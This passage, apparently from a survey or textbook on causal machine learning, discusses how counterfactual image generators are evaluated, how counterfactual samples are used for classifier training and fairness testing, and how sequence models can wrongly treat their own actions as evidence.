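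Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect backtracking counterfactuals to be easier to learn from data than interventional ones, because they depend only on the mapping from noise to variables and not on the individual equations. But data often don't determine even that mapping. The two coin models from earlier fit the same observations and experiments but compute Y from the noise in different ways. If U keeps its value, they give different values of Y under backtracking, as they do under an intervention.

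## Measuring whether only the right attributes changed

A causal graph determines which labels change after an intervention, but a network still has to draw an image that matches those labels. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a set of face photographs in which the older people tend to be men and the younger people women. In its causal graph, age affects hair colour, but age and gender don't affect each other. If a young woman in the photographs were older, her hair might be grey, but her gender should stay the same. An image editor that has learned only correlations may turn her into a man, and may leave her hair brown.

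Supplying the right labels doesn't fully prevent this. A network trained on few images of old women may still draw features common in men whenever its inputs include "old". In *Causal-Adapter*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in a stripped-down version of their system, where adding a beard to a woman's face also made the rest of the face look male.

Pan and Bareinboim also prove that labelled photographs almost never determine the correct counterfactual image, even if we know the causal graph. The labels cover only part of what we can see. For instance, wrinkles may depend on age and unrecorded factors, so we can't tell from the data how wrinkled this woman would be in the counterfactual image.

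### Tests without a correct answer

Researchers rarely have a correct image for comparison, so they test for properties that a counterfactual should have. In 2023 Miguel Monteiro and colleagues turned axioms about causal models into three such tests, called composition, effectiveness and reversibility.

Let G(x, a, b) be the image we get by inferring the noise behind image x, given its attributes a, and then regenerating the image with attributes b. The counterfactual is x* = G(x, a, a*), where a* are the attributes after the intervention. Let d measure the difference between two images, let C_k be a classifier that predicts attribute k from an image, and let L measure the error in a prediction.

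| Test | What should hold | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Setting attributes to their actual values changes nothing | d(x, G(x, a, a)) |
| Effectiveness | The image shows the new value of attribute k | L(a*_k, C_k(x*)) |
| Reversibility | Undoing the edit restores the original | d(x, G(x*, a*, a)) |
| Invariance | Attribute j, a non-descendant of the target, keeps its value | L(a_j, C_j(x*)) |

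The formulas for composition, effectiveness and reversibility follow *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). (Tian Xia, the lead author, is not the Xia whose neural causal models were described earlier.) Invariance is the effectiveness test applied to attributes that should stay the same. For the distance d, researchers often use LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in a trained network and gives identical images a score of 0. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do.

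Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, applied composition repeatedly, using each output as the next input. On CelebA, their best model had an LPIPS error of 0.122 after one round and 0.240 after ten.

The evaluation leaves out reversibility because some interventions can't be undone. In a model of CelebA, changing a man with a mustache into a woman should also remove the mustache. The new image no longer shows whether he had one, and most men in CelebA don't. Changing the gender back will therefore usually give a man without a mustache, even if the model is correct.

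Melistas and colleagues also measured minimality, which is whether an edit changes no more than it has to. Their measure compares a network's internal representations of images. A counterfactual scores well if it is far enough from images with the old attribute but closer to the original than real images with the new attribute usually are.

A wrong model can pass all these tests. In the earlier example with a cause C and an effect E, two equations fitted the same data but gave different answers for what E would be if C were changed to 1. For a case where C was 0 and E was 0.8, one gave 1.8 and the other 1.2. Suppose the equation that gives 1.2 is wrong. It still passes composition, because it returns 0.8 when C stays at 0, and reversibility, because it returns 0.8 when C is changed back to 0. It passes effectiveness because any E above 1 shows that C is 1. The wrong answer may even score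 better on minimality, since 1.2 is closer to 0.8 than 1.8 is.

### Classifiers that use the wrong clues

The classifiers in these tests predict causes from an effect, and they usually learn from data with the same correlations as the generator's. If a gender classifier has learned to associate wrinkles with men, it may label a woman male after the generator correctly makes her older, and the test would then count a good edit as a bad one. An age classifier that relies on grey hair would pass an edit that changed only the hair.

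*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* tries to remove one such clue. Hospitals usually X-ray a standing patient from behind, but patients too ill to stand are X-rayed from the front. A classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, could therefore use the direction of the X-ray as evidence of disease. The researchers trained a separate effusion classifier for each direction, and used another classifier to choose between them for each generated image.

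They also rescored their images with six publicly available effusion classifiers. Their system, RadCF, changed the effusion status in 65.9 percent of cases when scored with their own classifiers, but in 32.0 to 47.2 percent when scored with the other six. The competing methods ranked in nearly the same order under all six, so comparisons between methods seem much more trustworthy than any single success rate. The researchers did this check only for effusion.

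The choice of classifier matters even more if developers have used classifiers to train the generator. The table compares four models on interventions that add or remove an effusion in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers had already fine-tuned the hierarchical autoencoder so that classifiers would recognise the intended attributes in its images.

| Model | Effusion changed | Sex preserved | Age error in years | Reversibility error |
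|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 14.7 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 | 0.058 |
| Flow on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 5.8 | 0.034 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 5.8 | 0.039 |

The autoencoder's near-perfect effectiveness fell to between 63 and 77 percent when measured with the six outside classifiers. Its edits also changed the apparent sex of almost a quarter of the patients. The age classifier is off by about 5 years even on real X-rays, so the other models' errors of 5.6 to 5.8 years mean that they hardly changed the apparent age. The error for the autoencoder was 14.7 years, which means its edits did change the apparent age.

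### Scoring well by changing nothing

An unedited image scores perfectly on composition, reversibility and invariance. The same autoencoder came close to this for interventions on age, with a reversibility error of 0.000 and sex preserved in 98.9 percent of cases, but it missed the requested age by an average of 22.5 years. RadCF missed by 9.4 years, with a reversibility error of 0.047.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues guard against this by comparing each method with two extremes, one that copies the original image and one that ignores it and generates a new image with the requested attributes. If a method's effectiveness is in the bottom quarter of the range between them, they treat the edit as not having happened and leave the method's preservation score out of the ranking. This rule excluded the method with the smallest visual change for baldness, 0.049, because its effectiveness score was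 only 0.039 out of 1.

Preservation scores can also penalise a correct edit. The X-ray researchers tried a causal graph in which an effusion affects the direction of the X-ray. When the graph required a new direction, they compared edits that changed the direction with edits that kept it. Both kinds of edit changed the effusion 82.7 percent of the time, but those that followed the graph had a higher reversibility error.

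### How guidance amplifies every attribute

Generated counterfactuals sometimes strengthen attributes that nobody intervened on, an effect researchers call attribute amplification. An earlier study found it in autoencoders fine-tuned against classifiers. Xia and colleagues identify classifier-free guidance as another source. Rasal and colleagues used this technique to make edits, such as adding eyeglasses, more reliable.

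At each denoising step t, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image x_t. With guidance, it makes one prediction with all the attributes c as inputs, ε(x_t, c), and one with none, ε(x_t, ∅). It then uses

ε(x_t, ∅) + ω[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

If the weight ω is 1, this is just the ordinary prediction from the attributes. A larger ω exaggerates the difference that the attributes make. In terms of probabilities, the model samples from a distribution proportional to

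p(x_t) · p(c | x_t)^ω

so it increasingly favours images from which the attributes are easy to recognise.

But c contains all the attributes, including those that should stay the same. Suppose we intervene to make a man smile, and two images differ only in how masculine the face looks. One is recognisably male with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. When ω is 1, this difference favours the more masculine face by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. When ω is 3, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Increasing the guidance to get a clearer smile therefore also makes the man look more masculine.

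Xia and colleagues' remedy, factored guidance, uses the causal graph to divide the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the attributes we intervene on and their descendants, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group has its own weight:

ε(x_t, ∅) + ω_aff[ε(x_t, c_aff) − ε(x_t, ∅)] + ω_inv[ε(x_t, c_inv) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

c_aff keeps the affected attributes and blanks out the others, and c_inv does the reverse. With ω_aff = 3 and ω_inv = 1.2, the smile gets the full exaggeration, but the preference for the more masculine face is a factor of only 1.5^1.2, or about 1.6.

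The method needs a network that encodes each attribute separately, but no special training beyond that. It makes three predictions per step instead of two. The formula assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image, so Xia and colleagues advise keeping closely related attributes together.

The test used 1,000 photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA. The table covers interventions on smiling. The scores for the three attributes are AUROC percentages, which measure how well a classifier can tell from the images which people have each attribute. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The reversibility error is an average difference between pixels.

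| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ω = 1) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| Global, ω = 2.5 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 89.3 | 0.234 |
| Factored, ω_aff = 2.5, ω_inv = 1.0 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 75.2 | 0.165 |
| Factored, ω_aff = 2.5, ω_inv = 1.2 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 0.164 |
| Factored, ω_aff = 2.5, ω_inv = 1.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 82.6 | 0.177 |
| Factored, ω_aff = 2.5, ω_inv = 2.5 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 88.7 | 0.236 |

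Ideally, guidance would not change the scores for "male" and "young". Global guidance raises the score for "young" by more than ten points, to 89.3. The same classifier scores 82.8 on real photographs, so the generated faces seem to show their age group more clearly than real ones do. Factored guidance with ω_inv = 1.2 produces equally clear smiles and changes the "male" and "young" scores by less than a point.

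But stronger edits can still change other attributes. When the intervention was on "young" and ω_aff was 3, factored guidance raised the score for "young" from 62.3 to 87.6, compared with 77.7 for global guidance. It also lowered the score for "male" from 95.7 to 90.0, so gender became harder to recognise. In their comparison with other methods, Xia and colleagues treat lower scores on such attributes as better, so a fall of 1.5 points ranks above a rise of 0.4, even though a fall is also an unwanted change. The guidance weights have to balance the strength of the intended edit against unwanted changes, and for now researchers choose them by trial and error.

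The same problem appears in medical images. On mammograms, intervening on breast density with global guidance added circular skin markers, which are unrelated to density. On chest X-rays, intervening on sex with ω = 3 raised the scores for the other attributes by an average of 10.7 points. Factored guidance reduced the average increase to 0.6 points and changed the sex attribute just as effectively.

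Xia and colleagues treat smiling, gender and youth as independent, although "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33 in the photographs. They attribute the correlation to how the data set was collected. A classifier trained on these photographs could use gender as a clue to age, so some of the measured change in one attribute may be a change in the other.

### Faces and brain scans since 2024

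In 2024 Melistas and colleagues published the first broad comparison of counterfactual image generators, running the same tests on three kinds of model. Hierarchical autoencoders did best on most tests, though on CelebA their images did not reflect the attributes until the researchers fine-tuned the models against classifiers. The main comparison left out diffusion models because nobody had yet adapted them to causal graphs with several interacting attributes.

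Causal-Adapter uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates images from text. Tong and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train a smaller one alongside it. The system turns the value of each attribute into an artificial word in the text prompt, and an extra term in training pushes the words for different attributes apart. Separate equations based on the causal graph calculate how an intervention on one attribute changes the others.

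The table compares it with the 2024 models on CelebA. The first four columns give effectiveness as F1 percentages. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Lower values are better for FID, composition and minimality.

| Model | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Composition error | FID | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
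| Hierarchical autoencoder | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| Causal-Adapter | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |

Causal-Adapter's images are much more realistic and keep far more of the original image. The hierarchical autoencoder still does better on age and baldness, perhaps because of its fine-tuning. Causal-Adapter also has the worst minimality score of the four. On brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, Causal-Adapter had an FID of 9.1, compared with 74.7 for the hierarchical autoencoder. The gain in effectiveness was much smaller, with the error in ventricle volume falling from 0.04 to 0.03.

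Tong and colleagues also used simulated images of a pendulum and its shadow, where physics determines what should change. Moving the light should move the shadow but not the pendulum. When they removed the causal equations, moving the light also moved the pendulum, and the error in its angle rose from 0.035 to 0.183. When they used an incorrect causal graph instead, the error in the angle was only 0.040, but the error in the shadow's length rose from 0.051 to 0.104.

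### Adapting a model to new X-rays

Good results on faces may not carry over to other images. RadCF added Causal-Adapter to RadEdit, a chest X-ray generator, and used the combination to change the patient's sex in the image. The change succeeded in 16.0 percent of cases. RadCF's own adaptation of the same generator, which replaces the text input with the attributes, succeeded in 54.7 percent.

RadCF starts from a generator trained on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and adapts it to another hospital's images. The researchers compared this with training from scratch on different amounts of NIH data. With about 5,000 images, the adapted model changed the patient's apparent sex 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained from scratch. With all 100,000 images, the model trained from scratch did better, at 95.2 percent compared with 86.7 percent. The adapted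 model still preserved patients better, with a reversibility error of 0.030 compared with 0.061.

Much of the benefit came from adapting the part of the model that encodes and decodes images. Without this step, the model distorted the new hospital's X-rays even when no attribute changed. Including it reduced the composition error from 0.092 to 0.015, but made almost no difference when the new images came from the original hospital.

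### Editing without inversion

Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared their inversion-free method, which shifts the original image directly, with running the same generator backwards to noise and then forwards again. On CelebA, both methods used an unmodified Stable Diffusion 3. They were about equally effective at changing age, with F1 scores of 0.866 without inversion and 0.856 with it, but the inversion-free edits changed the image far less (0.078 against 0.369 on LPIPS). For beards, the inversion-free method scored only 0.215, against 0.522 with inversion. It also failed almost completely on baldness, which the researchers think was rare in the generator's training data.

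On brain scans from ADNI, they asked for larger ventricles, which allowed them to measure how much of the requested change each method delivered.

| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requested change delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Visual change before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Visual change after an edit and its reversal | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

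The inversion-free method's edits were much easier to reverse, partly because they were smaller. A doctor might prefer inversion to see the full effect of larger ventricles, but might not if the rest of the brain needs to stay the same.

In another experiment, Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained a generator from scratch and found that it often produced similar faces for different people. Their tests had missed this fault because the faces had the requested attribute and differed from the original photographs by about as much as a proper edit of each person would have.

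## Counterfactual samples as training and test data

Image classifiers often rely on misleading correlations. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a classifier can learn to recognise the grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. Adding generated pictures of cows on beaches to the training data weakens the correlation between cows and grass. Generated pictures can also reveal the problem. If replacing the grass behind a cow changes the classifier's prediction, the classifier must be using the background.

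Training and testing with counterfactual samples both require a generator that changes only what the intervention should change. If adding a beach to a picture of a cow also makes the cow look like a seal, the picture is unsuitable for either use.

### Three ways to set the other attributes

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three ways of deciding what happens to an image's other attributes when we change one of them. We can hold the rest fixed, update them by association, or propagate the change along the arrows of a causal graph. Take the earlier case with X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and change Y to 3:

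| Method | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Rest fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Association | random, with mean 1.5 | random, with mean 4.5 |
| Causal | 1 | 3 |

Setting Y = 3 while holding X and Z fixed ignores Y's effect on Z. The associational method samples X and Z from their distribution given Y = 3, so it changes X even though X is a cause of Y. The causal method leaves X unchanged and updates Z, which gives the interventional counterfactual.

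Ibrahim and colleagues built all three versions on a hierarchical autoencoder. The causal version has a normalizing flow for each arrow in the graph, and the association version adds flows that run against the arrows. The version that holds the rest fixed has no graph. Each version learns to predict missing attributes from the image, because medical records are often incomplete.

They first tried the methods on coloured handwritten digits from Morpho-MNIST. They wrote four causal graphs, generated a data set from each, and trained all three versions on every data set. In one graph, the digit affects the colours of both the strokes and the background. The table shows how well the colours in the generated images fit the true distribution after the intervention, measured by log-likelihood (higher is better).

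| Attribute changed | Attribute scored | Rest fixed | Association | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Stroke colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Digit | Background colour | −2.55 | −1.75 | −1.72 |
| Stroke colour | Background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| Background colour | Stroke colour | −1.04 | −2.72 | −1.04 |

If the digit changes, holding everything else fixed is wrong because the colours should change too. Relying on association is wrong when only one colour is changed, because the other colour then changes as well, even though the two are correlated only through the digit.

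In another data set, thickness affects brightness, and brightness affects stroke colour, so an intervention on brightness should change the colour but not the thickness. Among the simpler methods, holding the rest fixed preserved thickness better than association did (−2.19 against −5.25) but was worse at updating the colour (−5.93 against −3.91). On all four graphs, the causal method was either the best or not significantly worse than the best.

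### The wrong graph

Ibrahim and colleagues then kept the data from the thickness example but reversed every arrow in the causal model. For each intervention, the causal method's performance fell to that of the worse of the other two methods.

The reversed arrows explain why. Thickness now has no descendants, so changing it leaves brightness and colour as they were, as if we had held them fixed. Colour is now a cause of brightness, so changing it also changes brightness and thickness, as we would expect from association alone. Intervening on brightness produces both errors, because thickness changes when it shouldn't and colour stays the same when it should change. As with the two models for X and Y, a model can fit the data well and still get interventions wrong.

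Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be preferable when the graph is uncertain. But choosing one still requires some causal knowledge, since each fails for some interventions. Holding the other attributes fixed is safe if the changed attribute affects none of them. Using association is safe if none of the other attributes causes the changed one and they share no hidden cause with it.

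### Effusions and age

Ibrahim and colleagues next used CheXpert, a set of about 187,000 chest X-rays. In their graph, age affects pleural effusion, and both affect lung volume. Patients with an effusion averaged 63.1 years old, compared with 58.7 for the others. The researchers cite clinical evidence that age is a cause of effusions, but say they are assuming this for the experiment.

Separate networks estimated the attributes of the generated X-rays:

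| Attribute changed | What they measured | Rest fixed | Association | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Shift in apparent age | 3.5 years | 9.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Lung volume | Shift in apparent age | 3.7 years | 10.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Lung volume | Effusion status wrongly changed | 32% | 56% | 31% |
| Age | Mismatch between effusion and new age | 23.7 years | 8.3 years | 8.3 years |

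For the last row, the researchers trained a network to predict age from effusion alone, then compared its prediction for each new image with the age they had requested.

Intervening on an effusion should leave age unchanged, but association clearly changes it. The shifts of 3.5 and 3.8 years may be mostly measurement error, because images generated for a requested age missed it by about 3 years under every method. The causal method preserves age about as well as holding it fixed does, and it also passes on the effects of a change in age. But it still changed the effusion status in nearly a third of the images when only lung volume should have changed. The labels were correct, so the error came from how the network generated the images.

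### A smaller gain in accuracy

To test whether better counterfactuals produce better classifiers, Ibrahim and colleagues created a misleading correlation between effusion and sex. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90 percent of the men in the training data were healthy and 90 percent of the women had an effusion. A classifier trained on these data can use signs of sex to predict disease.

They trained each generator on the biased data and had it produce one synthetic image per real image, with the proportions reversed. They then trained an effusion classifier on the real and synthetic images together and tested it on real X-rays without the added bias. They repeated this for 21 combinations of bias level and share of labels available. The table shows the average AUC as a percentage, which the previous section called AUROC. Without synthetic images, the average was 78.9.

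| Synthetic images | Rest fixed | Association | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals of real images | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Entirely new images | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

With counterfactuals, the causal method did about two points better than holding the rest fixed but only 0.1 better than association, which beat it in 9 of the 21 combinations. Association therefore produced training data that was nearly as useful, even though it wrongly shifts a patient's apparent age by almost ten years.

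This is probably because the experiment hardly penalises mistakes about age. The misleading correlation involves sex, which has no arrows to or from the other attributes in the graph. All three methods break this correlation in the same way, by generating more men with effusions and more healthy women. Association also makes patients with effusions look older, but they are older on average in the test data too, so a classifier that uses age as a clue can still score well.

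The causal method outperformed holding the rest fixed mainly when few labels were available. With all the labels, the three methods performed similarly. With 20 percent of the labels and a bias level of 0.8, the AUC was 85.0 without synthetic images, 86.3 with the rest fixed, 87.9 with association and 89.3 with the causal method. Ibrahim and colleagues think the graph makes up for some of the missing labels. Association provides most of the same benefit, so much of it doesn't depend on the direction of the arrows.

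Augmentation didn't always help. With all the labels and a bias level of 0.9, the classifier scored 85.1 without synthetic images and 85.0 with causal counterfactuals. When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion, it scored 50.3, about the same as guessing, and causal counterfactuals raised this only to 52.7. The generator's training data included no men with effusions, just as CausalGAN's included no women with mustaches. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in text generation, where a language model writing up facts from a causal model tends to replace unusual combinations, such as a high income with low spending, with more typical ones.

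Entirely new images worked slightly better on average than counterfactuals. Counterfactuals looked more realistic, because each starts from a real X-ray, but they were less varied. When few X-rays had labels, there were few originals to modify, and the variety of the new images mattered more. Counterfactuals tended to do better when most of the labels were available.

### The gap between age groups

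The mistakes about age matter more when we compare age groups. Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert using 10 percent of the labels, then tested them on MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays. They divided the patients into five age groups and measured the difference between the highest and lowest group AUCs.

| Training data | AUC | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 87.3 | 8.7 |
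| Counterfactuals, rest fixed | 89.1 | 6.2 |
| Counterfactuals, association | 89.4 | 7.7 |
| Counterfactuals, causal | 89.7 | 6.7 |

All three methods reduced the gap, but association reduced it least. When association removes an effusion, it also draws a new age from the distribution for healthy patients, who tend to be younger. When it adds one, it draws an older age. The synthetic images therefore repeat the link between age and disease, and the classifier learns to rely on that link. The other two methods don't change age, so they produce more images of young patients with effusions and old patients without them.

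Holding the other variables fixed did slightly better here than the causal method. Leaving a cause alone is enough to keep it unchanged, and a causal graph is needed only to work out what else should change.

The synthetic images were meant to reduce the gap between the sexes, but that gap was only 2.1 points to begin with and was still 1.9 to 2.0 points with counterfactuals.

### Recombining shape, texture and background

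An earlier system built its causal assumptions into the way it draws a picture. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, used separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape network produces a mask m, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. With texture f and background b, each pixel of the image is

x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

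Each network receives its own class label, so the system can draw an ostrich shape with the texture of a strawberry against an underwater background. The causal graph has no arrows between shape, texture and background, so changing one while holding the other two fixed is the same as intervening on it.

Sauer and Geiger trained classifiers to recognise shape regardless of texture and background. They tested them on handwritten digits whose colour or texture nearly always matched the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The table shows the percentage of test digits the classifier recognised, where guessing would give 10%.

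| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| With ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| With recombined images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

The ordinary generated images reproduce the misleading correlation, so they hardly help. The improvement therefore comes from the new combinations and not just from more data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a similar control, comparing a "teacher" that decides which counterfactuals to add to the training data with one that decides at random.

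The improvement on photographs was smaller. Sauer and Geiger measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced backgrounds typical of an object's class with random ones. Training on recombined images reduced this drop from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 95.6 to 94.2 percent.

A year later, Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this work in *Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*. They found that the main claims largely held, and most of their results on digits were within 5 percent of the published ones. The largest exception was wildlife textures, where they got 62.8 percent instead of the published 85.7 when they trained on both original and recombined images, and 81.4 when they trained on recombined images alone. They ran most experiments only once, so they describe their results as indicative.

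Counterfactual images helped less reliably when the training data had another misleading attribute. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) made the digits 0 to 4 thin and 5 to 9 thick in the training data. Sauer and Geiger's system has no separate part for thickness, so its shape network cannot learn that a zero could be thick. Training on its images lowered accuracy on coloured digits from 46.4 to 42.2 percent. It still raised accuracy from 43.3 to 47.5 percent when the backgrounds were also coloured, and from 28.3 to 43.8 percent with wildlife textures.

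Reddy and colleagues' method learns to change one attribute of an image while keeping another fixed, and it reached between 65.6 and 92.4 percent on the same three data sets. They also tested hair-colour classifiers on photographs of blond men, who are rare in CelebA. Their method raised accuracy from 70.6 to 79.6 percent. Sauer and Geiger's method gave 69.3 percent, which is not clearly different from the starting point given how much the results varied between runs.

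More recent work has also questioned the belief that image classifiers rely too heavily on texture, which was one of the reasons for building the system. That belief came largely from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture in these pictures also covers the background, making it a stronger signal than the shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard classifier kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Breaking the link between texture and class may therefore matter less for ordinary photographs than it seemed in 2021. The results on backgrounds don't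 depend on this argument.

### Testing a face classifier for bias

Counterfactuals can also test a classifier that someone else has trained. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) developed ImageCFGen for this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. ImageCFGen is a GAN that follows a causal graph and has an added encoder for abduction.

They tested a classifier trained on CelebA to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive". For each of 10,000 photographs, they compared its answer for the regenerated face with its answer for the counterfactual. They defined bias as

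bias = P(not attractive → attractive) − P(attractive → not attractive)

where each term is the probability that the counterfactual changes the answer in that direction.

| Change to the image | Answers that changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
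| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

Brightening the whole picture changed about as many answers as making the skin pale, but those changes went equally in both directions. When pale skin changed an answer, it nearly always changed it to "attractive". The formula captures this difference, but it can also hide unfairness to individuals, since a classifier that changed a fifth of its answers in each direction would have a bias of zero.

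Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs for a face and its counterfactual. For black hair and pale skin, this reduced the bias from 0.159 to 0.032, and accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

They described their system as an early prototype that was unsuitable for deployment, and later tests support that caution. In Melistas and colleagues' composition test, this kind of GAN considerably changed the facial features and background of CelebA photographs. On Morpho-MNIST, the original set-up failed to train properly, so Melistas and colleagues had to use a modified version. Dash and colleagues' comparison partly allows for such errors, because both faces come from the same code. But the classifier is then tested on faces that may not look much like those in the photographs.

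Later researchers have tried to make the test images more reliable. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) restricts each edit to the parts of the image that show the attribute. In tests on a model with known biases, the biases found with its images were closer to those found with real photographs than other methods' results were.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA photographs. Five annotators checked the edited images for features that had changed wrongly, and only 230 images passed. A second group of annotators judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5 percent of those 230.

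### Fair to each face but not to each group

Jung and colleagues used their images to test classifiers that predict blond hair. They measured how often changing a person's apparent sex changed the prediction. They also measured a group gap, the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true hair colour got a given prediction.

| Training | Predictions that changed | Group gap |
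|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| With counterfactuals added | 4.7% | 44.7 points |
| With a penalty for different predictions | 2.5% | 51.0 points |

The penalty, which resembles Dash and colleagues', made the classifier much more consistent for each face but widened the gap between the groups. On a second set of faces, both ways of using counterfactuals made predictions more consistent but slightly widened the gap.

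Jung and colleagues explain this with an attribute such as hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs but isn't caused by features such as a beard or a jawline. A correct counterfactual therefore changes the beard and jaw and leaves the hair length unchanged. A classifier can give the same answer for the original and the counterfactual and still rely on hair length, which differs between the groups. Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier's answers never change under the intervention, the group gap is at most the difference such attributes make to its predictions.

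Earlier studies of tables of personal records had found that the two kinds of fairness occurred together. In causal graphs of such records, sex usually has no causes, so anything correlated with it is assumed to be its effect and changes when sex is changed. In a photograph, "sex" means a set of visible features, and other features can be correlated with them without being their effects.

As a remedy, Jung and colleagues train the new classifier to imitate an ordinary one, which relied less on hair length, while still penalising different predictions for a face and its counterfactual. They report that classifiers trained this way can satisfy both kinds of fairness. If the photographs were edited by association, the hair would change along with the face. This would also expose the reliance on hair length, but it wouldn't show whether the hair or the face had changed the prediction.

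## Sequence models and their own outputs

A language model generates each token, a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. Similar networks can generate actions, such as moves in a game, from a record of earlier actions and their results. In the training data, people produced the earlier words and actions, but when the model is in use, it produces some of them itself.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that a sequence model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about things it has never observed.

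### Two boxes

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. An expert knows where it is and opens the correct box 90 percent of the time. We record which box the expert opens and whether it contains the prize, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and, whichever one they open, find the prize 90 percent of the time.

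Now the model plays in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it chooses at random, and the choice happens to be left. If it conditions on that choice as it would on the expert's, it calculates

P(prize is left | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A random choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. In the causal graph, the prize's location affects the expert's choice, and both affect what the expert finds. Setting the choice from outside leaves its causes unchanged, so P(prize is left | do(left)) is still 0.5.

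Let θ be the location, a the action and o anything the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew the location would have acted this way. The truncated factorization removes the same factor.

Later evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose the model can shake the chosen box before opening it, and a box rattles 75 percent of the time with the prize inside and 25 percent of the time without it. If the left box doesn't rattle, the probability that it holds the prize should fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The model that conditioned on its own choice lowers its probability only from 0.9 to 0.75.

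In Ortega and colleagues' version the expert is always right, so the model becomes certain of winning whichever box it opens. They make the same argument about text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who name an author usually know who it was, so the model takes its own guess as evidence and goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. If the model treated the name as an intervention, the next words would still have to follow on from "Maxwell", but the name would no longer count as evidence that the writer knew who the author was.

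### Five slot machines

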